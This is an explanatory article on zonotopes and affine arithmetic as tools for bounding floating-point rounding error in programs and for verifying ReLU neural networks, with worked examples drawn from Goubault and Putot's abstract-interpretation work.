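# Zonotopes for bounding numerical error in programs and verifying neural networks

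## Rounding error, sound bounds and neural networks as programs

A zonotope is a convex polytope, symmetric about its center, formed by sliding a point along a line segment, then sliding the resulting shape along another segment, and so on a finite number of times. In the plane, two segments give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. Given ranges for a program's inputs, an analyst can compute a zonotope that contains every combination of values the program's variables may take, then check whether it contains any unsafe values. Researchers first used zonotopes this way to bound numerical error in floating-point programs, and from 2018 they also used them to prove properties of neural networks. The method draws on a model of machine rounding, interval arithmetic, whose main weakness it corrects, and abstract interpretation, the theory of what makes a computed bound correct.

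### Floating-point numbers and rounding

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it cannot represent most real numbers exactly. A binary floating-point number has the form M · 2^(e−p+1), where M is a signed integer of at most p bits and the exponent e lies in a fixed range. The precision p is 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. With p = 3, the numbers from 1 up to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. The gaps double from 2 up to 4, which leaves 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and they double again from 4.

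The IEEE 754 standard, adopted in 1985, requires each basic operation to return the exact result, rounded. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, derive from this rule a bound on the error of any single operation. Write fl(r) for the floating-point number nearest to the real number r. As long as r does not exceed the largest number of the format,

|r − fl(r)| ≤ max(δr · |fl(r)|, δa),

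which is the form that Putot (2013), in *Static Analysis of Numerical Programs and Systems*, uses throughout her lecture notes on the subject. The relative constant δr is the unit roundoff, 2^−p: about 6.0 · 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁶ in double. The absolute constant δa matters only for results so close to zero that the format has run out of exponents. It is 2^−150 in single precision and 2^−1075 in double. In single precision the two parts of the bound meet at the smallest normal number, 2^−126, because 2^−24 · 2^−126 = 2^−150.

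The constant 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, so a single-precision program stores a nearby number that is too large by 1.49 · 10⁻⁹, about a quarter of what the bound allows. Goubault and Putot (2015) calculate in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Numerical Programs and Systems* that if the program then adds 0.5, rounding the sum contributes another 2.23 · 10⁻⁸. Such small errors are mostly harmless, but a Patriot anti-missile battery in the Gulf War missed its target widely because its clock advanced in steps of 0.1, in 24-bit fixed-point arithmetic, and the errors accumulated.

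Rounding can also leave an operation with no effect. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so a counter that grows by 1 stops at 16,777,216. Boldo and colleagues mention the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in real arithmetic but eventually stops changing when computed term by term in floating point.

Cancellation is harder to spot. *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (Lafage, 2020) gives an example in three-digit decimal arithmetic. The exact value of 3.34² − 3.33² is 0.0667. The squares are 11.1556 and 11.0889, which round to 11.2 and 11.1. Their difference is 0.1, which is about 50% too large and has no correct digit. The subtraction was exact, but it removed the leading digits the two squares shared and left mostly the earlier rounding errors. Rewriting the expression as (3.34 − 3.33) · (3.34 + 3.33) gives 0.0667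 in the same three digits.

A small error at each step is therefore no promise of a small error at the end. Putot, Goubault and Martel (2003), in *Static Analysis-based Validation of Floating-Point Computations*, give an extreme case, the sequence

x₀ = 11/2, x₁ = 61/11, xₙ₊₁ = 111 − (1130 − 3000/xₙ₋₁)/xₙ.

Its exact limit is 6. After thirteen passes through the loop, the program computes 100 in single precision, while exact arithmetic gives about 5.93. Here and below, a variable's rounding error is the accumulated difference between its value in finite precision and the value that the same operations give in real arithmetic.

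To bound the rounding error, an analyst represents the error in each operation as an unknown and tracks how the unknowns affect the result. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (Tao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example x₁x₂ + x₃ in single precision, with each variable between −1 and 1. Without underflow, the machine computes (x₁x₂(1 + e₁) + x₃)(1 + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are unknown but at most 2^−24 in size. Subtracting the exact value and dropping the term with e₁e₂ gives an error of x₁x₂e₁ + (x₁x₂ + x₃)e₂. Since |x₁x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁x₂ + x₃| ≤ 2, the error is at most 3 · 2^−24, or 1.8 · 10⁻⁷. A rigorous analysis also bounds the dropped term, which is smaller by seven orders of magnitude. The bound is guaranteed but may be loose. The error expression reaches its maximum at, among other points, x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1, where the machine actually computes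 1 · 1 + 1 = 2 with no error.

Tao and colleagues think worst-case guarantees are often too loose to use, because they cover inputs of negligible probability. They propose instead a threshold that the error stays below with, say, 99% probability, given a distribution for each input. This makes sense for GPS readings, which engineers model with normal distributions of very wide or unbounded support, but less so when nobody knows the distribution or an adversary picks the inputs. An older probabilistic method, CESTAC, runs a program several times with random rounding and estimates the number of correct digits from the spread of the results. It assumes that rounding errors are independent and average to zero, which Putot, citing counterexamples by William Kahan, says is often wrong. Zonotope analyses are mostly worst-case, and their users accept some looseness in return for a bound that holds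 for every input in the range.

### Intervals and the correlation they discard

The oldest way to compute with ranges is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore was using for error analysis by 1959. It replaces each number by a pair of endpoints and each operation by a rule on endpoints:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The product of the intervals [a, b] and [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. A computer must round the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up, and IEEE 754 provides rounding modes for this. The result then contains every value the operation can produce from operands in the two intervals.

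The interval rules use only the endpoints of each range, which can make the bounds too wide when quantities are related. This is called the dependency problem. For example, let x lie in [0, 1] and compute x − x. The answer is 0 for every x, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], the same as for two unrelated quantities with that range. Putot gives a slightly more complex example. Let a lie in [−2, 0] and b in [1, 3], and set x = a + b, y = −a and z = x · y. Interval arithmetic gives x in [−1, 3], y in [0, 2] and z in [−2, 6]. But z could reach 6 only if x were 3, which needs a = 0, and y were 2, which needs a = −2. The exact range of z is [−2, 2.25].

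Loops make this overestimation worse. Suppose a program repeats x := x − 0.5 · x, starting from [0, 1]. The true range halves each time, so after ten rounds it is [0, 1/1024]. Interval arithmetic adds the widths of x and 0.5 · x, which multiplies the width by 1.5 per round. After ten rounds the interval is more than 57 wide, even though the true values are shrinking toward zero. Affine arithmetic, which the zonotope methods use, avoids this by recording which sources of uncertainty each variable depends on.

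### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot's abstract interpretation (1977) is a general theory of analyses like these. Its starting point is the concrete behavior of a program, for instance the set of all values that its variables can have at a given line, over all permitted inputs. That set is usually too large to enumerate. The analyst therefore picks a family of abstract descriptions that a computer can store, such as one interval per variable. The concretization of a description X, written γ(X), is the set of actual values that X stands for. For each operation f of the program the analyst then supplies an abstract transformer F, a rule that turns one description into another. F is sound if

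for every x in γ(X), f(x) lies in γ(F(X)).

The theory is practical because the condition applies to one operation at a time. If γ(X) covers all values before an operation, γ(F(X)) covers all values after it, and the same holds for each later operation in the program. Where two execution paths meet, the analyzer joins their descriptions into one that covers both.

A loop from Goubault and Putot's slides shows how an analyzer bounds a variable by repeated estimates. An integer x starts anywhere in [−100, 50], and the program adds 1 as long as x < 100. At the head of the loop, x is either an initial value or one that has come back from the body. The first estimate is [−100, 50]. The body turns it into [−99, 51], and joining the two gives [−100, 51]. The upper end rises by 1 each round until the estimate is [−100, 100]. The test then lets only [−100, 99] into the body, which turns it into [−99,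 100]. The estimate already contains this interval, so the analyzer has reached a fixpoint, a description that covers every run. On leaving the loop, x is at least 100 and at most 100, so x = 100. This takes about fifty rounds. Analyzers usually reduce the number with a widening, which jumps ahead to a larger description, sometimes an infinite one, and loses precision as a result.

In the textbook version of abstract interpretation, each concrete set has a best abstract description. For a set of reals, this can be the smallest interval that encloses it. However, a set may have no single smallest enclosing zonotope, and the union or intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope. Putot therefore uses a relaxed version of the framework that needs only the concretization function.

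No algorithm can decide, exactly and for all programs, whether a nontrivial property holds. Putot describes three ways to work within this limit. One can give up automation and build the proof by hand in a proof assistant, or give up soundness and accept a bug-finder that misses some bugs. Abstract interpretation gives up completeness. A sound analysis misses nothing, but it may warn of behavior that never occurs. Suppose the program with z above goes on to compute 1/(z − 4). The interval for z is [−2, 6], which contains 4, so the analyzer has to warn of a division by zero. This is a false alarm, because z never exceeds 2.25. A sound analysis that raises no alarm gives the user a proof, but after an alarm the user has to find out whether the program or the abstraction is at fault.

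Soundness also depends on which arithmetic f stands for. The rule [a + c, b + d] is sound if f is addition of real numbers, but it may not be if f is floating-point addition, because the rounded sum can be just above b + d when b + d is not a floating-point number. A bound proved for a program in real arithmetic therefore may not hold when the program runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### ReLU networks and the verification question

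A feedforward neural network with ReLU activations is a short program in this sense. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b with a fixed weight matrix W and a fixed bias vector b, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·), to each entry, replacing negative entries with 0. The final layer usually omits the ReLU. The program has no loops, so there are no fixpoints to compute, and the only branching is in the maximum. An analyzer needs two abstract transformers, one for affine maps and one for max(0, x).

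Verifying a network f means determining whether f(x) satisfies a given condition for every input x in a box, which is defined by a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. In image classification, the box often contains all images that differ from a given one by at most some ε in each pixel, and the condition is that the correct class scores higher than every other class. Testing can find a counterexample, but it cannot practically show that none exists. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so the corners of the box alone number 2^784. Exact case analysis is possible in principle, because the network is an affine map once one fixes which neurons are positive, but k neurons allow up to 2^k cases.

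Interval arithmetic takes little computation on neural networks but, as usual, gives loose bounds because it ignores how values depend on shared inputs. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and output y = h₁ − h₂. Interval arithmetic gives h₁ in [0, 2], h₂ in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 2], so it can't rule out a negative output. But y = 2x₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₁ + x₂ otherwise, so y actually lies in [0, 2]. An output of −1 would require both h₁ = 0, which happens only at x₁ = x₂ = 0, and h₂ = 1, which happens only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Real networks have thousands of neurons that all depend on the same inputs, and interval bounds lose precision this way in layer after layer.

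Like any other program, a neural network runs in rounded arithmetic, often at low precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which came into use for training networks, has a precision of p = 8 bits, so one rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. Boldo and colleagues add that machine-learning hardware often lacks clear documentation of its arithmetic, which makes it very difficult to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on it.

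### A short chronology

João Comba and Jorge Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993, for computer graphics. In *Static Analysis of Numerical Programs and Systems*, the slides of her habilitation defense, Putot (2012) dates the start of the program-analysis work to a 2001 paper by Eric Goubault, who bounded rounding errors with intervals and traced them to the operations that caused them. Goubault, Matthieu Martel and Putot developed the idea into FLUCTUAT, an analyzer for C programs, at the French research center CEA. They had a first prototype by January 2003, and Airbus had used the tool for the A350 by 2015. Goubault and Putot published their first zonotope-based analysis of program values in 2006. Khalil Ghorbal's Taylor1+, a version of the zonotope domain for the general-purpose library APRON, followed in 2009. From 2018, other researchers used zonotopes to verify neural networks.

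## Affine forms and zonotopes

Affine arithmetic keeps track of where the uncertainty in each quantity comes from by writing the quantity as an affine form,

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ.

The coefficients x₀, …, xₙ are known numbers. The εᵢ, called noise symbols, are variables with unknown values between −1 and 1, and each stands for one independent source of uncertainty. Two quantities that depend on the same source share its symbol.

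An input in [a, b] becomes (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)ε, with a symbol that no other form contains yet. To turn a form back into an interval, let each symbol take whichever of the values −1 and 1 pushes the sum furthest. The range is therefore

[x₀ − r, x₀ + r], where r = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|.

### Sums and multiples

Addition and multiplication by a constant work coefficient by coefficient:

αx + βy + ζ = (αx₀ + βy₀ + ζ) + (αx₁ + βy₁)ε₁ + … + (αxₙ + βyₙ)εₙ.

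In real arithmetic this step is exact. In x − x, for example, every coefficient cancels, leaving 0. The loop x := x − 0.5 · x, which made the intervals in the previous section grow, now starts from 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. One pass gives 0.25 + 0.25ε₁, and the range stays exact after any number of passes.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) state in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* that such a computation stays sound as long as, at any moment, a single assignment of values to the noise symbols makes every form equal to its true quantity. The analyzer's own rounding must preserve this condition. Suppose an exact result is ε₁/3 and the analyzer rounds the coefficient to two decimals. Rounding up to 0.34 widens the range but is unsound. If another variable is exactly 0.34ε₁, the analyzer will compute a difference of 0 between the two, when the difference can be as large as 0.0067. A sound form is 0.33ε₁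 + 0.0034ε₂, where the new symbol ε₂ covers the part lost to rounding.

### Products

Multiplying two forms gives

xy = x₀y₀ + Σᵢ (x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ)εᵢ + (Σᵢ xᵢεᵢ)(Σᵢ yᵢεᵢ).

Everything before the last term is an affine form. The last term is quadratic, and the analyzer replaces it with a new symbol εₙ₊₁ whose coefficient is large enough to cover it. The simplest choice is (Σ|xᵢ|)(Σ|yᵢ|). A smaller one uses the fact that squares are nonnegative. Since εᵢ² lies in [0, 1], the term xᵢyᵢεᵢ² has its midpoint at xᵢyᵢ/2 and extends |xᵢyᵢ|/2 to either side. The midpoints go into the constant, and the new coefficient is

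½ Σᵢ |xᵢyᵢ| + Σᵢ<ⱼ |xᵢyⱼ + xⱼyᵢ|,

the formula in Putot's notes.

The difference matters for the false alarm in the previous section, about a division by z − 4 with z = (a + b) · (−a). Here a = −1 + ε₁ and b = 2 + ε₂, so the factors are 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ and 1 − ε₁. The simple coefficient gives z = 1 + ε₂ + 2ε₃, whose range [−2, 4] still includes 4, so the alarm remains. The smaller coefficient gives z = 0.5 + ε₂ + 1.5ε₃, with range [−2, 3], which removes the alarm.

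Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, compare several more elaborate bounds for this coefficient. They think the practical benefit is limited because the linear terms usually dominate the product, except when the factors have small constants relative to their other coefficients, as in this example.

Affine arithmetic can give wider bounds than interval arithmetic on a single operation. For example, if x = 2 + ε₁, with range [1, 3], the simple product formula gives x² = 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₂, with range [−1, 9]. Using the smaller coefficient for ε₂ raises the lower end only to 0. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 9], so it can bound 1/x², while the affine form leads to a division by zero. Rump and Kashiwagi's implementation in the MATLAB toolbox INTLAB addresses this by storing an ordinary interval with each affine form and using both.

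The advantage of affine forms over intervals grows as inputs get narrower. For x(10 − x) with x in [3, 5], the exact range is [21, 25], intervals give [15, 35], and affine arithmetic with the simple formula gives [21, 27]. For x in [3.9, 4.1], the exact range is [23.79, 24.19]. The interval result is still five times as wide as that, while the affine result is [23.79, 24.21]. The new coefficient shrinks with the square of the input width, so an analyst who splits the input range needs far fewer pieces than with intervals.

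### Linearizing other functions

Division, square roots and exponentials follow the same pattern. For a function f on [a, b], the analyzer picks a line px + q and a bound Δ with |f(x) − (px + q)| ≤ Δ for every x in the range. It then represents f(x) as px + q plus Δ times a new symbol. Plotted against x, this is a parallelogram with vertical sides of length 2Δ that encloses the curve.

There are three common ways to pick the line. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the tangent at the midpoint and bounds the remainder with the second derivative. The Chebyshev approximation makes Δ as small as possible. For a convex or concave function, its line has the slope of the chord between the endpoints and runs halfway between that chord and the parallel tangent. The minimum-range approximation, for a function that is also monotone, uses the slope at the endpoint where the curve is flattest, and the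 resulting form has exactly the range of f. For 1/x on [1, 2], with x = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁, they give:

| Method | Form for 1/x | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor at the midpoint | 0.792 − 0.222ε₁ + 0.125ε₂ | [0.444, 1.139] |
| Chebyshev | 0.707 − 0.250ε₁ + 0.043ε₂ | [0.414, 1] |
| Minimum range | 0.750 − 0.125ε₁ + 0.125ε₂ | [0.5, 1] |

The Chebyshev form's lower bound is the furthest below the true minimum of 0.5, but the form expresses most of the result in terms of ε₁, which later operations can cancel. Rump and Kashiwagi tested this on the expanded polynomial of (x − 3)⁸ for x within 10⁻⁴ of 4, where the true values are all within 0.001 of 1. Interval arithmetic gave [−658, 660], minimum range gave [0.945, 1.063] and Chebyshev gave [0.978, 1.026]. Minimum range does better when the sign of a result matters. On [1, 9], the Chebyshev form for 1/x goes down to −0.33, so taking its square root would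 raise a false alarm.

Rump and Kashiwagi also used Gaussian elimination to solve a random system of 20 linear equations, with coefficients uncertain by one part in 10⁸. Interval arithmetic put the first unknown between −202 and 210, while affine arithmetic narrowed it to between 4.05967 and 4.05973 but took about 22 times as long.

### The zonotope of several forms

The separate ranges of x and y leave out the symbols they share. Stolfi and de Figueiredo use the pair

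x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄
y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

Here x lies in [11, 29] and y in [6, 14]. The points (x, y) that the two forms can produce together are a zonotope. Write c for the vector of constants, here (20, 10), and A for the matrix with one row per noise symbol and one column per variable. Its rows are the generators, here (−4, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1). The zonotope is the set

{c + Aᵀe : every entry of e lies in [−1, 1]}.

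Each generator g stands for one of the segments that build up the zonotope around c, the one from −g to g. In the plane, n generators with different directions give 2n sides, so this one has eight. In the drawing, each o is a point with whole-number coordinates inside the zonotope, and each dot is a point that only the two intervals allow:

```
 y
14  . . . . . . . . o o o o o . . . . . .
13  . . . . . . o o o o o o o o o o . . .
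12  . . . . o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o
11  . . o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o
10  o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o
 9  o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o . .
 8  o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o . . . .
 7  . . . o o o o o o o o o o . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . o o o o o . . . . . . . .
    11                20                29  x
```

The corners, counterclockwise from the lower left, are (17, 6), (21, 6), (29, 10), (29, 12), (23, 14), (19, 14), (11, 10) and (11, 8).

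An analyzer rarely needs the corners. To check a linear condition, it needs to know how far the zonotope reaches in one direction t. Move the center to 0, so that the points are Aᵀe. Then

t · (Aᵀe) = (At) · e = Σᵢ (At)ᵢeᵢ ≤ Σᵢ |(At)ᵢ| = ‖At‖₁,

because no eᵢ exceeds 1 in size. Setting each eᵢ to the sign of (At)ᵢ attains the bound, so the reach is exactly the 1-norm of At. For t = (1, 0) this gives 4 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 9, the radius of x. For t = (1, 3), the vector At is (−10, 3, 2, 0), with norm 15, so x + 3y lies in 50 ± 15. The two intervals alone would give 50 ± 21. The 0 in At means that t is perpendicular to the generator (3, −1), and so x + 3y = 65 is the line along one side of the polygon.

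*A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) uses the same formula to compare zonotopes. A centered zonotope with matrix X lies inside one with matrix Y exactly when ‖Xt‖₁ ≤ ‖Yt‖₁ for every direction t.

### An example: checking a square root

Goubault and Putot illustrate the method on a program that approximates √x for x in [1, 2] by a second-degree Taylor polynomial around 1,

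z = 3/8 + 3x/4 − x²/8,

and then computes t = z² − x, which would be 0 if z were exactly √x. The input is x = 3/2 + ½ε₁. Its square is 9/4 + (3/2)ε₁ + ¼ε₁², and since ε₁² lies in [0, 1], the analyzer replaces it with ½ + ½ε₂:

x² = 19/8 + (3/2)ε₁ + (1/8)ε₂
z = 77/64 + (3/16)ε₁ − (1/64)ε₂.

The range of z is [1, 1.406], close to the exact [1, 1.375]. For z², write z = 77/64 + u. The uncertain part u is at most 3/16 + 1/64 = 13/64 in size, so u² lies between 0 and 169/4096, and (169/8192)(1 + ε₃) covers it. Then

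z² = (77/64)² + (77/32)u + (169/8192)(1 + ε₃)
t = −261/8192 − (25/512)ε₁ − (77/2048)ε₂ + (169/8192)ε₃.

Adding up the coefficients puts t in about [−0.139, 0.075]. To find the exact range, set h = x − 1, which turns t into −h³/8 + h⁴/64. This falls from 0 at x = 1 to −7/64, or about −0.109, at x = 2. The affine bound is therefore about twice as wide as the exact range, while interval arithmetic gives [−1.61, 2.06], which is 17 times as wide as the affine bound. The coefficient of ε₁ also helps locate the worst input. It is negative and the largest in magnitude in t, so the error is probably worst at ε₁ = 1, that is, x = 2, which the exact range confirms.

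The remaining looseness comes from ε₂. It stands for 2ε₁² − 1, but the analyzer treats it as independent of ε₁. The value of t reaches 0.075 only if ε₁ and ε₂ are both −1, but ε₂ is 1 when ε₁ is −1.

The constants here differ from those in the 2009 preprint, which contains errors. The preprint gives the constant of z as 19/16, or 76/64, which is off by 1/64. At x = 3/2, where ε₁ = 0, the true value of z is 78/64, but the preprint's form reaches only 77/64, so it is unsound.

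### Boxes, octagons, polyhedra and Taylor models

Zonotopes are one of several ways to describe the values of p variables. In the table, n is the number of noise symbols, or the number of inputs for Taylor models.

| Description | What it can express | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Box | a ≤ x ≤ b for each variable | 2p |
| Octagon | ±x ± y ≤ c for each pair of variables | about 2p² |
| Polyhedron | any linear inequalities | no fixed limit |
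| Zonotope | bounded symmetric sets, linear correlation | (n + 1)p |
| Taylor model of degree k | a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval, for each variable | p · (C(n + k, k) + 2) |

For the pair drawn above, the smallest enclosing box has area 144. The smallest octagon adds the constraints 19 ≤ x + y ≤ 41 and 1 ≤ x − y ≤ 19, which reduce the area to 124. The zonotope has area 100 because its slanted sides have slopes that octagons don't allow. For other sets, an octagon fits more tightly. An octagon can describe the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly, but the smallest zonotopes that contain it, such as the unit square, have twice its area because zonotopes must be symmetric. A zonotope also cannot express a condition such as x ≤ y on its own, and tests in programs often produce such conditions. In *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, Ghorbal, Goubault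 and Putot handle tests by combining zonotopes with boxes, octagons or polyhedra.

Every box, octagon and zonotope is also a polyhedron, so polyhedra can represent every shape that the other three can. However, polyhedron operations can take exponential time, while octagon operations typically take time cubic in the number of variables. A zonotope with 100 generators in ten dimensions takes 1,010 numbers to store, while a list of its faces can have 3.8 trillion entries. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (Adjé, Garoche and Werey, 2014) gives the complexity of the zonotope domain as linear in the number of noise symbols, then extends the domain with products of symbols.

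Putot points out that shape is also a poor guide to accuracy on nonlinear programs, because accuracy depends heavily on how each description handles products. In *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations*, Goubault and Putot analyze a program that computes the expanded form of (x − 1)⁴ for x in [0, 1]. The exact range is [0, 1], and their zonotope analysis gives [−1.70, 2.25]. Polyhedra are more expressive than zonotopes, but a polyhedra library that first replaces each product with a linear approximation gives [−7, 6.75].

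A Taylor model describes a variable by a polynomial in the inputs and an interval for the remainder. A first-order Taylor model is nearly an affine form, except that an affine form represents the remainder with noise symbols. If w = x², then w − w is 0 in affine arithmetic, but in a first-order Taylor model the two remainder intervals do not cancel. Higher-degree models can represent curved relations but need many coefficients. For example, a degree-2 polynomial in 100 inputs has 5,151. Goubault and Putot (2012), in *Automatic determination of numerical properties of software and systems*, keep the degree low because program variables usually have wide ranges, whereas Taylor expansions are most accurate near one point.

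### Keeping the number of symbols down

Each uncertain input, nonlinear operation and correction for the analyzer's own rounding adds a noise symbol. A loop with three multiplications adds at least three per pass, so after a thousand passes a form may have 3,000 coefficients, and each further operation must process them all. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), which uses a zonotope to represent the weights of a model during training, reports that the number of symbols grows exponentially if none are removed.

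An analyzer can drop a symbol without losing precision once no variable still in use contains it. Otherwise it has to merge symbols. In a single form, (|c₁| + |c₂|)ε₃ can replace c₁ε₁ + c₂ε₂, since it covers the same range. With several variables, each one needs its own new symbol. Suppose x = ε₁ + ε₂ and y = ε₁ − ε₂. Replacing both with 2ε₃ would wrongly imply that x always equals y. The forms x = 2ε₃ and y = 2ε₄ are sound, but they describe a square of area 16 around the original diamond of area 8. Merging also loses the connection to what the old symbols represented, which is a reason to keep the symbols of program inputs.

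This method is called boxing: the analyzer keeps some generators and encloses the others in an axis-parallel box, which needs only one generator per variable. In the pair drawn earlier, boxing ε₂, ε₃ and ε₄ gives

x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 5ε₅
y = 10 − 2ε₁ + 2ε₆.

This saves one symbol and leaves the ranges of x and y unchanged, but the area grows from 100 to 112. Another method, absorption, stretches some generators to cover the ones it removes. The generator (2, 0) of ε₃ equals −0.2 · (−4, −2) + 0.4 · (3, −1), so multiplying the generator of ε₁ by 1.2 and that of ε₄ by 1.4 covers everything ε₃ contributed. The area grows only to 103.2, but the radius of y grows from 4 to 4.8. Which method is better depends on what the program does next.

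Boxing a set repeatedly can make its bounds much too wide, a problem known as the wrapping effect. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an enclosing box √2 times as wide. If each step of a computation turns the set by 45 degrees and the analyzer then boxes the result, the width grows about a thousandfold in 20 steps, even though rotation alone doesn't change the set's size.

Giving even tiny rounding errors their own noise symbols can keep bounds finite. Rump and Kashiwagi iterated the Hénon map, which sends (x, y) to (1 − 1.057x² + y, 0.3x), from a starting box with a radius of 10⁻⁵. Interval arithmetic gave infinite bounds after 46 iterations. Affine arithmetic kept the bounds small for all 500 iterations they ran, but only when rounding errors had their own noise symbols. Collecting these errors in a separate error term without correlations made the bounds infinite after 74 iterations.

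Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, choose between boxing and absorption for each generator separately, by estimating the effect on the next step. If that step multiplies the set by a matrix M, boxing a generator g first costs

‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁,

where |M| and |g| contain absolute values. This is the extra size of the enclosing box after the step, and it is 0 if g is parallel to an axis. They tested the method on eleven problems in reachability analysis, which computes all the states a dynamical system can get to over time. On most of them it gave tighter sets than the best of four established methods, for about 10% more running time on average. It did worse on a few, which Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to poor predictions of the next matrix.

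## Keeping the relation between inputs and outputs

Suppose a function f returns x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise, and a program computes f(x) − x for an input x in [−1, 1]. The result is always 1 or −1, but an analyzer can prove a bound close to this only if its description of f relates the output to the input.

### A smaller shape can be a worse abstraction

Goubault and Putot use this program to explain why they do not compare zonotopes by shape alone. The input is x = ε₁. The two branches return ε₁ + 1 and ε₁ − 1, and the form

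y = ε₁ + η₁

covers both, where the new noise symbol η₁ stands for the uncertainty about which branch ran. Subtracting the input leaves η₁, which proves that f(x) − x lies in [−1, 1].

As a shape, this description is wasteful. The points (ε₁, ε₁ + η₁) fill a parallelogram of area 4, while the pairs (x, y) that really occur lie on two segments, one from (0, 1) to (1, 2) and one from (−1, −2) to (0, −1). The parallelogram with these segments as opposite sides has area 2, and no smaller convex set contains both. It is also a zonotope:

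x = −0.5η₂ − 0.5η₃
y = −1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃,

where η₂ stands for x − y and η₃ for y − 3x. However, the main program still holds its input as ε₁, and ε₁ no longer occurs in either form. The subtraction therefore gives −ε₁ − 1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃, with range [−3, 3]. The smaller shape does imply that y is within 1 of the x inside f, but it has lost the connection between that x and the one in the main program.

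Zonotope methods in other fields usually accept this loss. In the reachability analysis of hybrid systems, for example, the operations are purely geometric. Goubault and Putot instead want a functional abstraction, a description that bounds the relation between the inputs and the current values. For x in [0, 10], affine arithmetic turns y = x² − x into 32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5η₁ with x = 5 + 5ε₁. Solving for ε₁ and substituting gives

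y = 9x − 12.5 + 12.5η₁,

a band around a straight line that contains the whole parabola. (The slides by Goubault and Putot have 10x − 17.5 here, which is a slip. At x = 0 it would put y between −30 and −5, when y is 0.)

### The functional order

Goubault and Putot divide the noise symbols into two kinds. Each central symbol, written ε, represents the same thing throughout the analysis, either an input or the nonlinear part of a particular operation. Perturbation symbols, written η, represent the uncertainty that comes from joining execution paths, and the analyzer may recombine them freely. Putot later treated the symbols for nonlinear operations as perturbation symbols too, so that central symbols represent only inputs.

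A perturbed affine set is a pair of matrices (C, P) with one column per variable. The first row of the central matrix C holds the constants, and each further row holds the coefficients of one central symbol. Each row of the perturbation matrix P holds the coefficients of one perturbation symbol. In the larger parallelogram for the variables (x, y) above, C has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and P has the row (0, 1). In the smaller one, C is zero, and P has the rows (−0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5).

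To compare two such descriptions X and Y, first fix the values of the central symbols. What remains of X is a zonotope whose center depends on those values and whose generators are the rows of P_X. X should count as more precise than Y if, for every choice of the central symbols, the remaining zonotope of X lies inside that of Y. In a direction u, the zonotope of Y reaches ‖P_Y u‖₁ from its center and that of X reaches ‖P_X u‖₁, so the centers may differ by at most ‖P_Y u‖₁ − ‖P_X u‖₁. Over all choices of the central symbols, the largest difference between the centers is ‖(C_Y − C_X)u‖₁. This gives the functional order:

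X ≤ Y exactly when ‖(C_Y − C_X)u‖₁ ≤ ‖P_Y u‖₁ − ‖P_X u‖₁ for every direction u.

A description stands for all functions from inputs to values that stay within its bounds. Putot shows that X ≤ Y holds exactly when every function that fits X also fits Y.

The functional order implies that the zonotope of X lies inside that of Y. By the triangle inequality, ‖C_X u‖₁ − ‖C_Y u‖₁ is at most ‖(C_Y − C_X)u‖₁, so X ≤ Y gives

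‖C_X u‖₁ + ‖P_X u‖₁ ≤ ‖C_Y u‖₁ + ‖P_Y u‖₁,

which is the inclusion test for centered zonotopes. If the centers differ, the same argument works with the constants kept apart.

The converse fails for the two parallelograms. Let X be the smaller one, Y the larger one and u = (1, 1). Then (C_Y − C_X)u has norm 2, P_Y u has norm 1, and P_X u = (−2, −1) has norm 3. The order would require 2 ≤ 1 − 3, which is false. When the input is ε₁ = 0.5, the larger parallelogram allows only the points with x = 0.5 and y between −0.5 and 1.5, while the smaller one still allows all of its points.

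An analyzer often replaces a description by a larger one, at a join or in a loop, and it needs an order of this kind because comparing ranges is not enough to make the replacement safe. Suppose the input is x = ε₁ and a function returns y = −x = −ε₁. The form ε₁ has the same range as y, [−1, 1]. If the analyzer replaced y by ε₁ and the main program then computed y − x, the analyzer would get 0, although the true result, −2ε₁, can be anything in [−2, 2]. The functional order rules out this replacement because the central coefficients differ by 2 and there is no perturbation term to cover the difference.

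Goubault and Putot prove that their transformers for assignments, sums, multiples and products are monotone, meaning X ≤ Y implies F(X) ≤ F(Y). So if X ≤ Y at one line of the program, the order still holds between their results after any sequence of these operations. Since the order implies inclusion, the ranges computed from Y also contain those computed from X.

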